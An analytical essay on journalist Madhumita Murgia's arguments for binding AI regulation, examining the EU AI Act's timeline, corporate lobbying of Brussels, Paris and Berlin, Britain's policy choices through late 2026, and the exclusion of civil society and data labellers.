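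Murgia's call for investment in "the science of auditing" applies to both voluntary tests and binding law. She told Hendrix that regulators in Britain and the US had started to work out how to evaluate AI and tell when it was going wrong. On the podcast she added that outsiders "without skin in the game" should do some of the checking, and that companies had made this harder by publishing less of their research. The AI Security Institute likewise calls model evaluation "a new and rapidly evolving science". A legal duty to test, such as the one European legislators wrote into law, achieves little if the tests miss the dangerous behaviour.

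Her own standard is stricter than either system. She told Hendrix that AI should not be used where it could deeply affect somebody's life until people "know for sure" how to audit it. Taken literally, that would probably rule out the tuberculosis software whose promise she admired in Maharashtra. Medical regulators accept some uncertainty. They ask how often a test is wrong, compare that with the alternatives and keep monitoring the test after approval. A similar standard for AI would keep most of what Murgia wants while letting a clinic with no radiologist use a tool that makes some mistakes.

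### The case against early law

Murgia accepts that regulation shouldn't choke innovation, and she told Haddad that governments don't want it to. Critics of the EU think regulation has already done so there. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that regulation is delaying access to the best models, which businesses need in order to compete and find security flaws before attackers do. She cited a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU, compared with the US.

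That is a real drawback, but the figure for Britain, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, was 7 per cent. Even if the Act explained the whole difference, it would account for only four of the EU's eleven percentage points. Older privacy or competition laws and companies' habit of launching at home first may explain some of the rest.

Donelan's objection that AI changes too fast for law is stronger. The Commission's original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, and legislators had to add one after ChatGPT made the omission obvious. The computing threshold is also likely to become outdated. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a dangerous model might fall below the threshold. Legislators expected this and let the Commission change the threshold without a new law.

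The EU's duties on general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. But in 2026 the EU postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, policing and public benefits. Most were due in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices were due in August 2027 and will now start in August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready.

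This delay supports Donelan's position, because legislators had set a deadline before anyone had settled how to audit the systems. It also supports Murgia's, because the people who must wait longest for protection are the ones she wrote about, such as workers and benefit claimants whose cases software helps to decide.

Waiting to legislate also has drawbacks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a Future of Life Institute report, according to which the world's largest AI companies weakened important safety commitments as their models grew more powerful. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI and Mistral, which both joined the Bletchley agreement, failed. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its grades are a critic's judgement. Still, the retreat is a problem for anyone who relied on earlier pledges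 in place of a law.

### Britain's choice in late 2026

The Labour government that took office in 2024 had planned to act sooner. It agreed with MPs that AI needed its own legislation, promised to consult on binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and said it would give the institute a legal footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026 the business committee found that Britain still had no legal framework for frontier AI safety.

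On 19 October 2026 ministers proposed a narrower measure, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith wrote that it would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and penalise those that refused. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports the government's more modest aim of learning how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Detailed rules would follow consultation with industry. The amendment would give ministers some of the powers the institute lacks, but because it is part of a cyber security law, it would not cover most of the harms in Murgia's book.

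Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international agreement before a general AI law. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek common safeguards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham set out four principles to MPs on 30 November, in an exchange published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He said people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check developers' safety work, perhaps from inside the laboratories. Governments should seek the greatest benefit from AI while limiting the danger.

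A good argument for this order is that most of the leading developers are in the US and China, where a British law would be hard to enforce, and that a company could respond to such a law by launching late in Britain or not at all. Burnham also said some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. But the business committee wanted domestic legislation alongside a global convention, and Burnham's principles don't prevent Parliament from working on both.

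Murgia expressed doubts about this kind of agreement in 2024, when she spoke to Haddad about principles drawn up by a United Nations advisory group. She admired the range of people who had written them but didn't know who would adopt them, or "how much water they hold" while companies governed themselves. She saw this as a reason for "actual government regulation". Burnham's proposal for independent checks would give outsiders the role Murgia wanted for them, but developers in Britain still decide whether to allow such checks.

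## Company lobbying and the people left out

Murgia prefers law to promises because she thinks power over AI is concentrated in a few companies. She told Haddad on the Washington AI Network podcast that the companies creating AI hold "an inordinate amount of the data, the investment, the knowledge", and that governments feel locked out. In Esquire's *How To Take Back Your Life From AI* (2024), an interview from the same month, she explained how governments come to depend on these companies. Much of the state now runs on cloud services (computers and software rented over the internet), which have only four or five major providers. A ministry that wants to introduce something quickly has to go to one of them, because it has neither the computers nor the expertise.

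She thinks companies have ended up governing themselves. The previous five years had brought "dozens and dozens of codes of conduct, all self-regulating", much as social media companies had written their own terms of service when no law applied. She argued that a company can't define what is ethical when it has to make a profit and its software affects people's jobs, mortgages or chances of bail.

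Murgia said little about how this power affected the EU AI Act. While defending the law, she told Haddad that "there was a lot of lobbying from the companies," but added that legislators had spent years on the act and consulted experts from around the world. She did not name the companies or say what their lobbying had changed. Documents and other journalists' reporting from 2023 give a fairly good idea of both.

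### OpenAI's requests and Altman's warning

OpenAI began lobbying before ChatGPT came out. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published a seven-page paper that the company had sent to European officials in September 2022. The draft law placed strict duties on "high-risk" AI. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It also asked officials to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work.

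The version the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not include the amendment and no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and some members of the Parliament had their own objections, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's paper mattered. The Parliament also added separate duties for developers of "foundation models", as negotiators then called general-purpose AI models. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category.

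*OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters in London on 24 May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. He was worried mainly about the high-risk category. The Financial Times carried similar quotes the next day, and Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, accused him of "blackmail" in response, AFP reported in the Malay Mail. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports that Altman wrote on 26 May that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". Neither AFP nor DW named the Financial Times reporter, so the story can't be credited to Murgia.

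The threat seems to have achieved little. MEPs had reached common ground on their draft earlier that month, and one of them, Sergey Lagodinsky, said individual changes were possible but the general direction would not change, according to The Decoder (2023). By February 2025 Altman was saying OpenAI would comply with the Act (PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). The 2022 paper, which the public didn't see for nine months, probably helped the company more than the widely reported threat.

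### How two start-ups won over Paris and Berlin

After the June vote, the Act went into trilogue, the closed negotiation in which the Parliament, the Council (which represents national governments) and the Commission settle the text of an EU law. Companies then lobbied the governments, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* published papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent them, obtained largely from Sweden under freedom of information rules. Meta's paper was 134 pages long and set its preferred wording beside each institution's version, article by article. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, Microsoft responded to a compromise on foundation models that the press didn't report until 17 October. Few unions or charities could have produced a document like Meta's, or known what to respond to so early.

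The largest obstacle to the Act, however, came from governments. In November, France, Germany and Italy unexpectedly rejected binding rules for foundation models. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, explained that the three wanted developers to regulate themselves, with the law covering only risky applications. The law would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model underneath it. Axel Voss, a German MEP, replied that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity, which was what the Parliament wanted to put into law. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that same month, lawmakers and experts told Reuters that his removal underscored the need for strict rules (*Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight*, carried by Fortune, 2023).

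France and Germany each had a national company to protect. The main lobbyist for Mistral AI, a French start-up only months old, was Cédric O, who had been President Macron's digital minister until 2022, when he was still calling for more regulation. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reported that France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues. Mistral and another start-up, Dust, attended a dinner with Macron. Dust's founder later marvelled that he could say something one week and hear the head of state announce it the next. He didn't say what the announcement was, so his remark is better evidence of access than of influence on the Act.

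In Germany, Aleph Alpha met with ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, including with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In its lobbying papers, the company argued for regulating the uses of models rather than the models themselves, and the German government took the same position.

These start-ups don't look much like the corporations Murgia described. Mistral had 22 employees, and no ministry depended on it. Politicians listened because they wanted a European rival to the American companies, and they also sought out the start-ups themselves. In April 2023 an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of the media coverage. National industrial policy therefore explains the November revolt better than American lobbying does.

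Murgia's argument still has some force here, because France and Germany wanted national champions partly to avoid relying on a few American companies. The exemption they sought would also have covered OpenAI and Google. Mistral soon needed a larger partner, and in February 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest €15 million in it and to train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. That remained a suspicion, but Murgia told Esquire that the British competition authority was examining Microsoft's ties with both Mistral and OpenAI.

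### Counting the meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory also counted meetings between lobbyists and EU politicians. The group isn't neutral, since it campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels and compares the technology industry with the tobacco industry, but it explained much of its method.

Its figures for the Parliament came from data that the group Parltrack had collected on 12 October 2023 from the meetings MEPs declare. Researchers counted a meeting as being about AI if its title or related field mentioned AI in any language, then used public information to sort the lobbyists into categories. They found 277 such meetings in 2023, of which 185, or 67 per cent, were with companies and trade associations, up from 56 per cent in 2019–2022. Civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business, had about one meeting in ten. Industry had 84 of the 97 meetings on AI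 with senior Commission officials, or 87 per cent, including ten with Google. Civil society had 12 and academics had one.

The Commission figure needs some caution, because in March 2024 the same group put the corporate share of high-level Commission meetings in 2023 at 78 per cent without explaining the change. It may have counted the whole year or defined corporate interests differently. Industry had most of the meetings on either figure.

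It is less clear what the meetings achieved. The counts cover only declared meetings, and some meetings about AI may not have concerned the Act. Officials writing rules for an industry also have good reasons to talk to it, and there are more companies than digital rights groups. The Parliament data stop in mid-October, before the November revolt, and neither count includes Aleph Alpha's meetings in Berlin or Mistral's in Paris. The figures are good evidence for Murgia's remark that companies lobbied a lot, but they largely miss the lobbying that came closest to removing the rules on foundation models.

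### What the companies got

A better test is to compare what companies asked for with the Act as passed.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default (OpenAI) | Granted, though their developers have separate duties |
| Regulate uses of AI and leave the models alone (Aleph Alpha, OpenAI, Microsoft) | Refused |
| Drop the duty to disclose copyrighted training material (Google, Microsoft, Meta) | Mostly refused: developers must publish a summary of their training data |
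| Remove references to independent experts (Microsoft) | Mostly granted: developers run their own tests, though the Commission can appoint experts |
| Put the strictest rules only on the most capable models (Microsoft) | Granted, mainly through a threshold of computing power |

Companies failed to keep foundation models out of the EU's AI Act, and the EU can now fine their developers. They had more success in shaping how much the Act would require and who would check compliance. According to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, negotiators dropped most of the duties the Parliament had wanted for all foundation models, including checks on fundamental rights. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and the group quoted him as proof that lobbying had worked. His remark also undermines the start-ups' warnings that the Act would kill European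 AI.

The people in Murgia's book had more at stake in a less publicised dispute over which systems counted as high-risk. The Commission's first proposal covered every system used in certain sensitive areas, including employment and policing. Uber called it "problematic" to include all AI used in employment. In October 2023 negotiators agreed in principle on a filter that would let developers decide that their own systems posed no significant risk. The Parliament's lawyers had warned that this gave companies wide discretion, and more than a hundred civil society organisations had objected. Murgia's chapter on an Uber Eats courier who worked out from his receipts that the company had underpaid him shows what can go wrong when a company is the only judge of its own software.

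Lobbying continued after the Act passed. In March 2025 Fortune published a letter from current and former MEPs who had worked on the Act, objecting to a draft of the code of practice that tells developers how to comply. Earlier drafts had required developers to assess the risks of large-scale discrimination and threats to elections, but the third draft made this optional. The Commission was also still seeking access to models in May 2026, three months before it could begin fining their developers. It was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their newest models, and Anthropic had not yet provided its Mythos model (AI Law Wiki's *News May 11 2026* (2026)).

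### The letter to Sunak

Civil society groups also had few seats at Bletchley Park. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and experts published an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, organised it with Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Mozilla, according to Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*.

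The letter's signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that concentrated on speculation about distant risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They gave examples of present harms, such as an algorithm firing somebody or a lender judging an applicant by postcode. They wanted the communities most exposed to AI to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed. Murgia said very similar things eight months later, but the organisers' announcements don't list her among the signatories, and she doesn't comment on the letter in her interviews.

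The signatories didn't say how many seats would count as equal, or who should choose the people to fill them. They acknowledged that some civil society groups had been involved, though in a "selective and limited" way.

In September the UK government had promised a broader summit that would draw on "a range of perspectives", and noted that the technology secretary had already met a cross-section of civil society groups. It gave no explicit reason for keeping the meeting small. There is a reasonable case for a small meeting, because the hosts wanted the US and China to sign the same text and developers to discuss dangerous abilities in their own models, and both are easier in a small group. But that is a better reason to limit attendance at a few sessions than at the whole event, which also covered AI's effects on society.

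Sunak made the criticism easier by interviewing Elon Musk on stage. Chatham House observed that an elected leader was asking a businessman for answers, a sign of power moving from states to technology companies. Ciaran Martin, who defended the summit, called the interview a "silly decision" in his reflections for the Blavatnik School of Government. He also accepted that worries about the dominance of great powers and rich companies were legitimate.

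### The AI Fringe

People who couldn't get into Bletchley could go to the AI Fringe, a separate series of events in London and elsewhere from 30 October to 3 November. Universities, companies and civil society groups took part, and the discussions were open to the public. Connected by Data, a critic of the summit that had helped organise the letter, also helped edit the Fringe's report.

A citizens' jury called the People's Panel on AI followed the Fringe and reviewed the results of the summit. Its members recommended a system of governance "that places citizens at the heart of decision making". The civil society contributors wanted the public to have a role in the AI Safety Institute and in the department that makes AI policy, and argued that voluntary codes don't make companies put safety first. These requests were more specific than the letter's. The organisers later welcomed signs that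 the government's policy on AI regulation reflected some of the Fringe's concerns, including bias and privacy. But ministers didn't have to answer the jury, nor did the companies at Bletchley have to hear it.

### Whom Murgia wants to hear

Murgia told Hendrix that sociologists, philosophers, teachers and doctors should have a say. She told Esquire that public servants and prosecutors should too, because AI is already part of their work and most visions of its future still come from the companies selling it. These people would bring knowledge that developers lack. Radiologists, for example, know which mistakes on a scan are dangerous, and teachers can tell when a pupil has stopped thinking.

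Her argument for data labellers is different because they have a claim on the companies as well as knowledge to offer. She told Vieira, an interviewer for LSE Business Review, that labellers in Nairobi earned about $3 an hour. That was decent pay locally, but they had no way to raise complaints. In Sofia she met Heba, a refugee from Iraq who supported her family by labelling data from home. When a new shift system stopped Heba from working in the evenings, she complained directly to the client, and the platform suspended her for a month.

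Murgia blames the customers as well as the labelling firms. In *Time To Hold Big-Tech Accountable For Using Cheap Labour* (Iyer, 2024), she named Amazon, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that should answer for fair pay, and asked why somebody in India should earn less than somebody in New Orleans for the same job. Economists' standard reply is that equal pay would remove the reason for sending the work to Kenya at all. Murgia partly concedes this when she says that the jobs have lifted many people out of poverty and that the workers have few other options. But her concern about workers' voice doesn't depend on equal pay, since a firm could let Heba complain without raising her wages.

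A seat at a summit would probably have done little for Heba either. In Murgia's examples, workers gained most when they organised or went to court. She told Iyer about unions that share data across borders and about the UK Supreme Court's ruling that Uber drivers count as workers, which entitles them to holiday pay and other benefits. She told Esquire that the Hollywood strikes and the spread of unions among gig workers gave her hope. Drivers could use these methods because they knew which employer to confront, but many labellers don't know which client they are working for.

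### The Rome Call and the UN advisory group

Murgia ends *Code Dependent* at the Vatican. While looking for people to interview, she had come across Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who advises the Pope on AI. He had helped draw up the Rome Call, a set of principles for protecting human dignity as technology changes. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took part, along with the Italian government, the UN's food agency and a senior scientist from IBM. Murgia later returned to see Jewish and Muslim leaders join the Pope in a declaration on AI.

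She told Haddad that companies have their own incentives and that she wanted people with different ones in the discussion, though she wasn't suggesting religious leaders had the answers. One of the rabbis, David Rosen, gave her another reason to invite them, which was that technology companies could learn from the great harm religions had done when they held too much power.

Murgia doubted that the UN advisory group's principles would bind anybody. The group was a similar mixture, and its members included both Benanti and Mira Murati, then a senior executive at OpenAI. Murgia didn't apply that doubt to the Rome Call, but it applies equally there. Wider participation can improve a set of principles, but somebody still has to enforce them. Microsoft's president could support human dignity in Rome while the company's lobbyists in Brussels were trying to remove independent experts from the AI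 Act.

### Ten questions and a licensing deal

Murgia told Hendrix that she took the idea for the ten questions at the end of her book from the DiVincenzo criteria, a short list of conditions that a practical quantum computer has to meet. She knew about the criteria from her husband, a quantum physicist. Physicists wrote them long before anybody could build such a machine, and still use them.

She asks who oversees an automated decision about bail or hospital care, and whether a system would break rules that apply to other devices. Her questions are harder to apply than DiVincenzo's conditions, because people disagree about what a fair wage is and measurement can't settle it. She described the questions as sitting above regulation and helping to inform it. They could help a hospital manager or school governor who has to decide whether to buy a product and may never read the AI Act.

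Another question is what companies owe the writers, musicians and others whose work they used to train their models, largely without paying. Murgia's own newspaper, the Financial Times, had signed a licensing deal with OpenAI, and Haddad asked whether this bothered her. She said no, and that she saw it "in an analytical way rather than an emotional way". As she understood the newspaper's view, OpenAI had already scraped the material, so the paper should be paid for it. She agreed that publishers deserved compensation but didn't think there was one right way to get it. The prices were secret, and she said it remained to be seen whether publishers had sold too cheaply.

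She sounded less detached when an Esquire reader asked about The New York Times, which had sued OpenAI instead. She said the subject "hits hard" because she was both reporting on it and affected by it. She thought it was important for respected institutions to take a stand for creative people, though she acknowledged that the dispute might end in a payment.

The Financial Times's licensing deal with OpenAI gives Murgia's employer a financial interest in a company she covers, and readers should know about it. The deal is also a small example of the imbalance she describes, since the newspaper was negotiating over material that OpenAI already had. But the newspaper had an archive to license and could have gone to court, while the labellers she met in Nairobi had much less to bargain with.
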